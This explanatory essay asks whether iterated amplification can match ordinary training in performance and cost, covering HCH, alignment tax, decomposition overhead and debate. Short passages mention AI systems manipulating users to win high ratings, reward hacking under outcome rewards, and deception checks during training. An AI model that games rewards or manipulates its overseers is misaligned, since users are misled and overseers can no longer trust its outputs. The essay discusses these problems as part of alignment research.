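# Can iterated amplification match ordinary training? Performance, cost and evidence

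## How iterated amplification works and what it competes with

Iterated amplification is a method for training machine-learning models on tasks too large or hard for any one person to do or judge. A person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answer so that it can produce a similar one directly, and the cycle repeats with the slightly better model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They wanted models to learn tasks that existing methods could not teach, and they thought that better ways of specifying complicated goals would make powerful AI safer. But developers already have other ways to train models, and will adopt this one only if its results are competitive.

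### The missing training signal

All training needs a signal, meaning a label, example or score that separates better outputs from worse ones. A program can sometimes supply it, for example by scoring a game of Go as a win or a loss, or by checking whether a list is in order. In other cases a person supplies it by labelling an image, steering a robot by remote control or judging what the system did. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short public account of the method, describes work where neither can supply it, such as managing every detail of the security of a large computer network. No one person can do that job, or understand enough of the situation to grade an attempt at it.

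Another such task is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, which Christiano and colleagues use as their running example. A developer could train a model to imitate human planners, but their judgment may be far from right. The developer could instead train the model on how real transit systems turn out, but each new data point would take about ten years to collect.

In practice, people use a proxy, something quick to measure that usually goes along with what they want. User satisfaction is a reasonable proxy for long-term benefit until a capable system starts to maximise it. The system may then learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For this reason, the authors treat the missing signal as a safety problem as well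 as a limit on what models can learn.

### One round, and then many

The method builds a training signal for big tasks out of signals that people can give for small ones. The person in charge, called the overseer or H, must be able to break a piece of the task into clear smaller pieces and to do the smallest pieces unaided. In OpenAI's network example, the task of defending a set of servers and routers splits into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The smallest pieces are questions such as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

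In each round, the training process draws a question Q. H writes a subquestion, and a copy of the current model M answers it. H reads the answer before writing the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of subquestions, k, writes a final answer A. H and the copies of M together form the amplified system, Amp(M). The training process adds the pair (Q, A) to the training data and trains M by ordinary supervised learning to produce A from Q without subquestions. The resulting network is the distilled model.

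For the transit question, H might ask which design is more useful, what each would cost in total, and what could go wrong. The question of usefulness breaks down further into likely ridership, waiting times, and whether any routes serve some passengers badly. Combining the answers requires both facts and value judgments, such as which risks the city should accept. The hope is that M learns those judgments from the combined answers while it learns to forecast ridership.

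Consulting a person for every training example would cost far too much. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict H's moves and use it in place of H to generate training data. They expect this model to need much less data than learning the full task would, since it only has to split questions and combine answers. Their implementation records H, trains the stand-in, produces answers and trains M all at the same time, although the process is easier to describe in rounds.

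At the start, M answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. M first learns to answer the few simple questions H can answer without help. H can then delegate those to M and answer slightly harder questions, which M learns in turn. M has to train on the subquestions as well as the main questions, or it couldn't help H. The amplified system only needs to do slightly better than M alone. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, their answer is still worth training on. The copies can also work one after another, so the method isn't limited to tasks that can be done in parallel.

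Some arithmetic shows why small steps might add up. Suppose H always asks k subquestions and M always learns its lesson perfectly. After one round M can do what H does alone. After two, it can do what H does with k helpers as good as H. After n rounds it matches a tree containing

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{n-1} = \frac{k^n - 1}{k - 1}$$

copies of H. With three subquestions and ten rounds that comes to 29,524 people, although producing any one training answer took a single H and three calls to M. Real models do not learn perfectly, so this is the ideal case and not a forecast.

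### HCH, imitation and approval

If the rounds never stopped, the tree would be infinitely deep. Christiano named this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with the help of people who each have the same kind of help, and so on without end. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, meaning that giving a person access to HCH produces HCH again, or Amp(HCH) = HCH.

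Training M to copy the answers of Amp(M), as in the round above, is imitative amplification. It reaches HCH only in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time. HCH is therefore a way to reason about what the method could achieve without practical difficulties.

In approval-based amplification, M instead proposes an answer, the amplified system rates it, and M trains to earn high ratings. The limit of this process is generally a tree in which people alternate with models, rather than HCH. Each model in the tree is trained to win the approval of a person who consults an earlier model, which was trained the same way. Hubinger notes one exception. If the overseer rates an answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it, the limit is HCH.

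Whether the model learns by imitation or from approval affects how well iterated amplification can compete with ordinary training. A model that imitates can only copy the amplified system's answers. A model that trains on approval may find an idea that no person in the tree would have had but that the overseer can recognise as good. It may also find ideas that only sound good, and Hubinger points out that if such ideas take a long time to fail, the approval-based version will look more capable than it is. Score comparisons could then overstate its ability.

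The two versions also require different things of the overseer. According to *A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI*, imitation is the most demanding because the overseer has to come up with a good action at every step. Approval only requires the overseer to recognise a good action, and standard reinforcement learning only requires them to recognise a good outcome. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward from the amplified system.

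### The rivals in 2026

Non-amplified training means any training without an overseer who splits questions, and the model it produces is the baseline. For language models, it usually starts with pre-training on a great deal of text, followed by supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

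The score can come from people, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method is limited by its raters, who can be fooled and cannot judge everything.

Or the score can come from a program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, keeps the objective used with human feedback but replaces the reward model. In its place, a checker compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs a piece of code. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) gives the objective as

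$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

Here x is a problem drawn from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and y is the full response of the model $\pi_\theta$, including its reasoning and final answer. The reward r usually depends on the final answer alone, which makes it an outcome reward. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this approach the dominant way to post-train large reasoning models. Developers have since extended it to agents that use tools over long tasks and get feedback based on whether they succeed, as *MInTRL* (2026) describes.

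The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Its training rewarded correct answers and the right format but did not grade the reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained this way learned to check and reflect on their own work without being shown how, and outperformed models trained only on worked examples.

That result changes the comparison with amplification, because long written reasoning does part of what H's subquestions do by letting a model solve a hard problem in steps that build on earlier ones. Under amplification, the steps come from a person's idea of how to split the problem, whereas outcome reward reinforces whatever steps tend to lead to right answers, whether or not a person would have chosen them. In 2018 the obvious rival to amplification was a model trained on correct answers that replied at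 once, but the rival now can reason at length before it replies.

Outcome reward also has weaknesses. The signal arrives at the end and shows whether an attempt succeeded, but not where it went wrong, a limitation that *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) aims to fix. Some developers also reward correct intermediate steps. Another concern is reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the task. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* holds that removing the learned reward model removes something a system could game, while *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) still lists reward hacking among the method's problems. They can both be right, because a persuasive wrong answer won't fool a program that compares two numbers, but a set of software tests may check much less than the programmer cared about.

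Leading developers combine these methods. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the product of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the alignment changes ranged from the mix of pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. A distilled model has to compare well with models produced by that whole process, which is very hard on tasks where answers can be checked.

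Transit designs have no external measure of quality. Christiano and colleagues say that with such a measure, nobody would need a person to propose a decomposition, because an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best. Amplification has most to offer on tasks where the baseline must rely on human ratings and proxies, but those are also the tasks on which it is hardest to tell which model did better.

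### Only the distilled model has to compete

A process that passes each question through thousands of people could not keep up with a modern AI system, as people new to iterated amplification often point out. One critic argued that a researcher on a hard problem might need a week to absorb what colleagues have already done, so a helper who exists for only a week would do nothing but catch up. The critic also doubted that a search could stay fast if no helper saw more than one branch of it. Christiano replied that he never intended the amplified process to be competitive, and that this was the whole point of iterating.

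The reply works because nobody runs the full tree. Each training answer uses one level of it, and the distilled model replaces everything below that level. When training ends, the developer discards the decomposition and keeps the distilled model, which takes as much compute to run as any other network of its size and output length. The model doesn't have to reason the way the tree would. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, and they consider this important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient. In all five of their toy tasks, running the decomposition as a program would have been inefficient, yet the distilled models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers.

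A clumsy decomposition can still add rounds of training, and the calls that produce each answer take compute. Christiano guessed that how fast the network can learn new things would usually be the tighter limit. A model also tends to lag behind the system it imitates. In the 2018 experiments, the distilled model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from. Christiano's reply deals only with speed. He called it an open question whether many short-lived helpers could do the scientist's work at all, even with unlimited time. If they could not, a model that learned to copy them perfectly would fail too.

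OpenAI's goal for the first experiments was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it. The same modest target suits the larger comparison, which has two parts. Performance competitiveness, as Hubinger calls it, is whether the distilled model does the work about as well as the baseline. What he calls training competitiveness is how much more the model costs to train and whether a developer could afford it.

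## Deciding what counts as competitive

The standard for competitiveness has to be set before the results are seen, because a developer who chooses it afterward can nearly always find one on which a new model does well. Hubinger ties performance competitiveness to the economic roles for which people want advanced AI, rather than to benchmark scores. Training competitiveness depends on who is doing the training, because a team with a reasonable lead must be able to carry out the process without losing that whole lead. Six extra months might be acceptable for a developer who is a year ahead but ruinous for one who is three weeks ahead.

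Imitative amplification could meet either condition and fail the other. Suppose imitating human language is a cheap way to teach a model, but hard scientific problems need flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. The developer could afford the training, but the model wouldn't be good enough. Now suppose the tree could solve anything. In one version of the scheme that Hubinger analyses, the amplified system regularly inspects the model for deception during training. If the models are too opaque to pass, training stalls and the developer loses the lead, even though the finished model would have been excellent.

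### Price and delay

In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) calls a safe system resource-competitive if it costs about as much as an equally powerful unsafe one, and date-competitive if it arrives at about the same time. (The distinction is in a footnote to his main argument, which concerns whether safe training can start from scratch.) A safe system could fail to be resource-competitive if the discoveries that make unsafe AI possible also make safe AI possible, but at a much higher price. It could fail to be date-competitive if it costs no more, but for some dangerous period nobody knows how to build it. Kokotajlo worried more about the second case.

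Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separated performance, cost and date, and argued that their importance depends on how AI development unfolds. If the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner wins outright, a rival system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days later. If AI agents take over the economy gradually, over decades, date hardly matters, and cost and performance decide the outcome. He rated iterated amplification as decent on date but weaker on cost and performance, though he called these ratings "hot takes".

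Delay is hard to measure in an experiment. Comparing two training runs from the same starting point can show differences in price and quality, but not the years of research that made one of the methods work. Some of the delay also disappears with practice. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, recalls in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the first pipeline for turning GPT-3 into an assistant took about nine months. By the time he wrote, the team could produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse data and code. He warns that this saving won't carry over to models whose work people struggle to evaluate, the kind amplification is meant for, because they need new methods.

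### How much extra cost is tolerable

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its users want. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of making a system aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative, including developers' time, compute and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum where aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness. According to LessWrong, Christiano distinguishes between getting companies and governments to pay the tax and doing research that lowers it.

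Leike measures lost quality in extra compute. If the aligned model scores lower, the tax is how much more compute it needs when answering to catch up. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. If it needs the best of four on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30% (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts the first answer as an extra). The tax can also be negative. On prompts from OpenAI's users, people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was less than a hundredth of the size. This measure assumes that extra attempts eventually close the gap, which they won't if the model lacks some ability altogether.

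Christiano has tried several times to say how large a tax would be acceptable. In an early essay, Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, he compares a system's cost with that of the cheapest system able to do the same task. He thought there was a good chance that society could handle a 10% gap between safe and unsafe systems, but that it was unlikely to handle a tenfold one, because the advantage would compound. If unsafe systems were ten times as productive, the people who invested in them would multiply their share of influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, depending on everybody else's returns, so even a tiny group of defectors would soon matter. In a companion essay, Arbital's *AI control on cheap*, he suspected that aligned AI could be 10% more expensive, or maybe even twice as expensive, without disaster. But he was aiming for a modest fixed cost that would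 not grow with the difficulty of the problem or the AI's ability.

The later statements are about how overhead should change as AI systems improve. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) wants an aligned AI to be nearly as efficient as a benchmark AI made from the same ingredients, and to stay so as the ingredients improve. Otherwise developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Christiano (2019) hopes that the overhead, as a share of the resources the baseline uses, will tend to zero as models grow more complex. At worst, he writes, it should be a constant factor. In the discussion under that post, he was open to studying methods with a polynomial slowdown, but not to dropping the limit on overhead altogether. Hubinger thought in 2020 that a constant factor would probably be fine, even for a developer racing a less careful rival.

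These standards look similar on small tasks but very different on large ones. Let n be the number of steps the baseline takes. The table gives the overhead, which is the number of steps the amplified scheme takes divided by n, under four invented rules for the scheme's step count.

| Baseline steps (n) | 1,000 extra steps | Twice the cost | log₂ n times the cost | n² steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
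| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1.001 | 2 | 20 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1.000001 | 2 | 30 | 1 billion |

On a machine that does a billion steps a second, the baseline finishes the largest task in one second. The same task takes two seconds if the number of steps doubles, 30 seconds under the logarithmic rule, and about 32 years under the polynomial rule.

Logarithms come up here because halving a million-step task about 20 times leaves single steps. If each level of halving takes as much compute as the baseline, the overhead is logarithmic. If each level takes half as much as the one above it, the total is n + n/2 + n/4 and so on, which never reaches 2n. Christiano used the same kind of sum when he remarked that total compute only doubles if copies of a model half the size oversee each model.

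Strictly, a logarithmic factor fails Christiano's 2019 standard because it has no upper limit, although it only triples here when the task becomes a million times larger. Even on the smallest task in the table, the logarithmic rule produces the tenfold gap that worried him. A constant factor of 50 would meet the standard, but hardly anyone would buy the product. An overhead of 1 + 0.01 log₂ n would fail it, despite being only 1.3 at a billion steps. A usable standard should therefore specify both an acceptable growth rate and an acceptable overhead at the task sizes people care about.

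The acceptable alignment tax depends on the use. Leike thinks that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, since its customers can switch easily. For AI systems doing alignment research, he thinks that a factor of 10 or even 100 could be acceptable. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. Carlsmith's definition of a solution, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, does not require developers to keep pace with extremely incautious rivals. Under Carlsmith's definition or in Leike's research case, iterated amplification could be worth using even if it were too expensive for a commercial product.

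### What a fair test has to state

A claim that a training method is competitive should first specify the tasks it covers. Hubinger expected imitation of human language to be competitive for general decision-making but not for fine motor control. He considered that good enough if the main economic uses of advanced AI turn out to be intellectual. An average over both kinds of work would hide the difference he predicted.

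The choice of baseline is more contentious. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His long-term goal was an aligned counterpart for every powerful technique, but at the time he was only trying to match two kinds of reinforcement learning: one that learns by trial and error without a model of its surroundings, and one that plans ahead, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. A commenter asked whether this baseline was "cheating", since rivals could use amplification too, and could cut tasks into larger pieces than safety allows. For example, a skilled translator relies on a feel for the language that is hard to split into small questions, so a rival that imitated the translator directly might do better than a system limited to small pieces.

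The objection seems right, so a test needs at least two baselines. One is the strongest non-amplified model available, which in 2026 usually means one trained partly on outcome reward. The other is amplification with its safety restrictions loosened. Both should start from the same pre-trained network as the distilled model, or the test will partly measure differences in pre-training.

Designers must also specify which resource the test holds equal. If it is training compute, every call that the overseer makes to the model counts toward amplification's total. If it is deployment compute, those calls aren't counted, and a distilled model that answers briefly may have an advantage over a baseline that reasons at length. Human work is better measured in hours than in number of labels, which can mislead because splitting a hard question may take a person an hour while choosing the better of two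 answers takes a minute.

Christiano's essay on cheap control describes a way to save those hours. Let R be a cheap reward, such as the money an agent earned, and let A be the overseer's approval. The agent receives R in every trial. In a random fraction ε of trials the overseer also judges the action, and the agent receives an extra (A − R)/ε. On average the reward is

$$R + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{A - R}{\varepsilon} = A$$

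With ε at 0.01, the agent in effect trains on approval although the overseer looks at one trial in a hundred. But the extra term adds noise. If A and R differ by 0.1, its standard deviation is about 1, ten times the difference it is supposed to convey. The method works best when R is already close to approval, but a baseline trained on R alone will also do well on those tasks.

Finally, the test has to specify the overseer's instructions, because they can affect both safety and capability. In an argument about HCH, Hubinger said it was probably aligned because it is only a group of people, whom the developer can instruct not to do reckless things such as running arbitrary programs. If such instructions also made the group less capable, he said, that was an objection to HCH's competitiveness, not its alignment. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, replied that this makes alignment trivial,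 since HCH would be perfectly safe but useless if everyone in the tree were told to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Calling HCH aligned therefore means nothing without also saying how competitive it is under the same instructions.

Hubinger granted the point but still thought that HCH made of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He also still preferred to discuss HCH for a particular H, since nobody knows what strange things the people might have to do to reach a given level of performance. His preference suits an experiment, because an experimenter can write H's instructions in advance but can't set the resulting performance. Dai's point still rules out reports that combine evidence of safety from a cautious overseer with performance scores from a less restricted one.

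These choices can change which model wins, as an invented example shows. Two models look for unlawful clauses in tenancy agreements, and lawyers have planted 1,000 such clauses in a test set. The distilled model finds 760 in one pass, at 2 cents an agreement. The baseline reasons for longer and finds 800, at 10 cents an agreement, so it wins if each model gets one pass. With a budget of 10 cents an agreement, the distilled model gets five passes. If it then finds 850 clauses with no more false alarms, it wins instead.

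Training costs can change which model is the better choice. Suppose the distilled model cost $3 million more to train and needs two passes to find 800 clauses. It then matches the baseline for 4 cents per agreement instead of 10, so it takes 50 million agreements to recover the $3 million. A national letting platform might process that many, but a city's housing office never would, so it should buy the baseline.

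### Tasks without an answer key

The lawyers knew which clauses they had planted. Nobody has a similar answer key for a city's transit designs, so the baseline has to train on a proxy, such as planners' ratings of its proposals. Using those ratings to compare the models favours the baseline, which was trained to score well on them, while using the amplified system as the judge favours the distilled model, which was trained on that system's output. Either model can therefore win under the measure it was trained on without producing a better transit system.

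Christiano's essay on cheap control contains a condition under which training on the overseer's approval would lose nothing. Let V be the value that people would really place on an action, all its effects included. The condition is that

$$\mathbb{E}[A(a) \mid E] = \mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid E]$$

for every action a and any evidence E that the model might have. An agent that maximises A then makes the same choices as one that maximises V. The overseer can be wrong about how many people will ride the trams, provided that the model had no way of knowing better. Christiano thought this a realistic goal, though not an obvious one, because the overseer could spend several hours and hundreds of questions to equally capable assistants on a decision that took the model a minute.

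Nobody can measure V, so experimenters cannot confirm the condition directly. They can look for failures, for example by giving the model a fact that ruins one design and seeing whether the overseer's rating of that design falls. They can also test the models on old cases. A transit authority could give both models the facts as they stood in 2010 and compare their advice with what had happened by 2020. That would work only for designs that somebody built, and only with models whose training text ends before the results came in.

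## Counting the cost of decomposition

The common claim that splitting a task into ever smaller questions adds only logarithmic overhead is true of the number of levels, but not of the amount of work in them. Whether the overhead of iterated amplification follows the number of levels or the amount of work depends on how H splits the questions and how the developer schedules the training.

### Depth and total work

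Suppose a question takes T steps of work. H splits it into b equal parts, splits each part into b more, and carries on until every part is a single step. The decomposition depth is the number of times H can divide T by b before reaching 1:

$$d = \log_b T$$

The bottom of the tree still holds all T steps. Counting every question from the top down gives

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{bT - 1}{b - 1}$$

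With 1,024 steps and b = 2, the tree has ten levels of splitting, 1,024 single steps at the bottom and 2,047 questions in all. Doubling the task to 2,048 steps adds only one level but 2,048 questions. Running the whole tree therefore takes more work than carrying out the steps in order.

One of the toy tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 shows how the splitting works. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each of 64 elements to a new place, with no two going to the same place. The question is where an element x ends up after k applications of the rule, written σᵏ(x). H can look up one application at a time and leaves the rest to the model, using two identities:

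$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)) \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

To find σ⁴⁵(x), H asks for σ²²(x) and gets y, then asks for σ²²(y) and gets z, and finally looks up σ(z). The exponent falls from 45 to 22, 11, 5, 2 and 1, so there are five levels. But the two questions about σ²² start from different elements, so H can't reuse the first answer. Run as an ordinary program, this decomposition makes all 45 lookups. Parallel work doesn't save time either, because the second half can't start until the first has produced y.

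H could instead peel off one application at a time, using σ⁴⁵(x) = σ(σ⁴⁴(x)). This is also correct and needs only one subquestion per question, but it takes 44 levels. For a task of 1,024 steps, peeling takes 1,023 levels, compared with ten for halving.

One task in the 2018 experiments was decomposed by peeling off one step at a time. To find the distance from x to y in a network of points, H asks for the first point z on the shortest path, asks for the distance from z to y, and adds one. This was practical because the network had only 64 points, so no shortest path could be long. A route through 10,000 road junctions would need about 10,000 levels of decomposition.

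### What distillation removes

With distillation, the amplified system doesn't have to work through the whole tree of subquestions for each training example. Once the model can answer questions about σ²², the system needs two calls and a lookup to produce a training answer about σ⁴⁵. Each call replaces 22 lookups with one run of the network, if the network can fit the computation into one run. Christiano and colleagues compare the method to dynamic programming, in which a program stores its answers to small problems and reuses them on larger ones. In amplification, the network replaces the table of stored answers.

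The model still has to learn one level at a time, because it can't learn from answers about σ⁴⁵ until its answers about σ²² are mostly right. The developer has to pay for the training that takes the model from each level to the next, and can schedule that training in at least three ways. Below, C is the cost of training the baseline, and the task has 1,024 steps, which H splits in half.

The simplest schedule trains a new model for every level. The developer trains one model on two-step questions, freezes it, uses it to help train another on four-step questions, and so on up to 1,024 steps. If every model is full-sized and takes as much training as the baseline, the total is 10C, which follows the logarithmic rule. With peeling instead of halving, the total would be 1,023C.

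The second schedule also trains ten models, but each is twice the size of the one before. If cost is proportional to size, the total is

$$C\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{512}\right) \approx 1.998\,C$$

The total stays below 2C however many levels there are. If the developer doubles the training data along with the model size, each model costs four times as much as the last, and the total stays below 1.34C. But if each model costs 90% as much as the next, the total approaches 10C as levels are added.

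The weakness of this schedule is that the models must shrink as fast as the questions do. If the final model has 100 billion parameters, the first of the ten has about 195 million. That may be enough for squaring a permutation. But forecasting ridership on one tram line takes nearly as much knowledge of cities, prices and people as forecasting it for the whole network, so a model half the size may not be good enough to help.

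The third schedule trains one model in one run. Throughout training, the current model helps H produce the answers that the model will learn from next. Christiano and colleagues used this schedule in 2018. Since there is no other model to train, the main extra work is producing the training answers.

To estimate that cost, take one run of the network over a piece of text, called a forward pass, as the unit. Learning from the text takes a forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. Epoch AI puts the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass for a typical deep network trained on large batches, so one update costs three units. If the developer trains on each answer r times, and producing the answer took k calls to the model, the overhead is

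$$\frac{3r + k}{3r} = 1 + \frac{k}{3r}$$

If each answer is used ten times, the formula gives 1.07 for the permutation's two calls and 1.33 for ten calls. Both are less than the rough doubling of computation per question that Christiano and colleagues reported, but their figure includes calls to the model that stood in for H, which the formula leaves out.

The formula omits depth because it assumes that the amplified run needs no more updates than the baseline. That is reasonable when there are few levels. Suppose the baseline needs a million updates and the model needs at least 10,000 to master each level. Ten levels then need at least 100,000 updates, which is well within the baseline's million. The 1,023 levels of a peeled task need more than ten million, so the overhead is above ten even though each training answer needs only one call.

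The 2018 experiments had a small delay of this kind. The subquestions went to a running average of the model over about 1,000 batches of training data, because early trials suggested this made training more stable. Christiano and colleagues found that the delay did not slow learning much. But a delay of that size at each of 1,023 levels could add up to about a million batches.

### What a call costs in practice

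Counting operations understates how long the calls take. A language model writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's weights and its stored record of the text so far, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains. An update, by contrast, can process all the tokens of a finished text together. For a strong reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, one round of generating attempts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

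A supervised baseline generates nothing during training, so the time overhead against it will be higher than 1 + k/(3r). But the strongest alternatives in 2026 train partly by reinforcement learning and already spend most of their time generating. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which generating attempts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of a training step's time.

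*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the compute of such a run into three parts:

$$F_{\text{total}} = F_{\text{rollout}} + F_{\text{update}} + F_{\text{reward}}$$

The first term covers the model's attempts, the second the learning from them, and the third any learned reward model that scores them. Approval-based amplification mostly adds to the third, since the overseer calls on copies of the model in order to rate each attempt. Let g be the share of the baseline's time that goes into generating, and suppose the overseer's calls produce m tokens for every token of the attempt. If every token takes equally long, the overhead in time is about

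$$1 + gm$$

If g is 0.85 and the overseer's checks are a fifth as long as the attempt, the overhead is 1.17. If they are as long as the attempt, it is 1.85. Ten calls, each as long as the attempt, raise it to 9.5, close to the tenfold gap that Christiano thought society was unlikely to handle. Against a modern baseline, the overhead therefore depends more on how much the copies write than on how many there are. Reusing old attempts won't reduce it much, because reinforcement learning usually needs fresh ones after every update.

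Sharing work between calls helps. In Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the model read each problem, such as a whole permutation or graph, once and reused that reading for many questions about the problem and all their subquestions. They found that this made training about ten times faster. The gain should be largest when many short questions are about the same long document.

Estimates like these can miss part of the overhead. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) reports on 132 training runs that included several kinds of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself that acts as teacher. The teacher's forward passes accounted for only part of the added overhead, because the methods also created extra work at other stages of training. Amplification does too, since it has to train the stand-in for H. Developers therefore need to time the complete run to measure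 the full overhead.

### Why the schedule matters in Christiano's toy model

The single run looks like such a good bargain that it's worth asking what makes it possible. Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* describes a setting in which it is not available. He imagines a box called Opt, which takes a program U that gives a score to every string of n bits and returns the string with the highest score:

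$$\text{Opt}(U) = \arg\max_x U(x)$$

The Opt box uses only n times as much compute as scoring one string, while trying all the strings would use 2ⁿ times as much. For n = 100, that is 100 times as much compute instead of about 10³⁰ times. Because a string of bits can encode a program, Opt can search for programs that do a job well, much as machine learning does.

An unaligned AI needs only two calls to Opt. The first finds a program that predicts the data from a set of sensors, one of which records a reward. The second finds a policy (a program that chooses actions) that earns a high reward when it interacts with those predictions. An aligned design may also use Opt, but it must make about as few calls.

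Iterated amplification needs a separate call to Opt for each level. The program U for one level scores a policy with help from the policy at the level below, so nobody can write U until the lower policy exists. Ten levels therefore take ten calls. The designer can't merge them into one by having U call Opt itself because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, Opt cannot run inside the function it is searching.

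Doubling the policy's size at each level, as in the second schedule, would make the scheme workable. Christiano wrote that this "could be OK", but thought a solution for Opt would more likely avoid anything like amplification.

Real training has less overhead because it improves a model through many small steps and has a working model at every step. That model can help define the goal of the next step without the extra computation of a separate search. Christiano described this as exploiting a property of local search, which moves from one candidate to a slightly better one nearby. The low overhead of the single run therefore comes from the way neural networks learn, and would disappear if some future method found good models in one step.

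Wei Dai asked what would keep the arrangement stable, since an update might make the model better at the main task but worse at the subquestions H was about to ask it. Christiano replied that the developer would train on both the main task and the subquestions that come up in evaluating it, with perhaps half the weight on each. He saw difficulties in this because the subquestions keep changing as the model does, and learning both must not be much harder than learning the main task alone.

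The second difficulty is a question of cost. If practice on the subquestions taught the model nothing about the main task, half of the training examples would be pure overhead, and the total would be

$$2\left(1 + \frac{k}{3r}\right)$$

At the other extreme, the baseline would need to train on the subquestions anyway. Models that learned the 2018 tasks from correct answers also had to start on smaller problems to learn in a reasonable time. Most real tasks probably fall between these cases, which would put this part of the overhead between one and two.

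### Checking a midpoint

Halving a permutation is slow partly because the second half can't start until the first is finished. This wait isn't needed if the model gives an answer first and H only has to check it. Suppose the answer is that a 1,024-step computation leads from state s₀ to state s₁₀₂₄. H asks for the state halfway through, s₅₁₂. The answer is correct if the computation leads from s₀ to s₅₁₂ in 512 steps and from s₅₁₂ to s₁₀₂₄ in another 512. These two claims can be checked independently, and each can be split again at its own midpoint. After ten rounds of splitting, each claim covers a single step.

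Midpoints can also turn some peeling tasks into halving tasks. H can ask for the middle junction on a long route instead of the first. This confirms a route of a given length exists, although it doesn't rule out a shorter one.

To use the method, someone must be able to write down the state in full. This is easy for a chess position or the memory of a small program, but much harder for a planner's half-finished thoughts about a tram network. H must also be able to tell whether one state follows from another. Finally, the model must supply the right midpoint, which it may only be able to find by doing the first 512 steps.

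In amplification, H asks copies of the model about both halves and trusts what they have learned. A person without trained helpers would have to go down every branch and check 1,024 steps. "AI safety via debate" (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who wins. This judge needs to follow only one branch.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate built on midpoints. Debater A names the middle state, and debater B says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left, which the judge checks. If A's original claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint A names, so an honest B can always choose a false half and eventually reach a faulty step. If the claim is true, an honest A names true midpoints,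 and B finds no mistake whichever halves it chooses. A judge who picked halves at random would have one chance in 1,024 of reaching a single faulty step, so the method relies on B to choose them.

For a computation of T steps whose states have size S, each honest debater does work proportional to at most T log T. Debater A runs the computation once. Debater B reruns T steps, then half as many, and so on, for a total below 2T. The extra log T factor in the debaters' work comes from keeping track of their place in the computation. The judge's work is proportional to S log T, and the number of questions people must answer stays constant as T grows. The name "doubly efficient" means that the honest debaters are efficient as well as the judge, whereas earlier theory had allowed debaters unlimited computation.

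The two debaters together take up to about three times as many steps as one model working alone. So debate uses a constant factor more compute to save human time, which is worthwhile when the judge is an expert who would otherwise have to read an entire contract.

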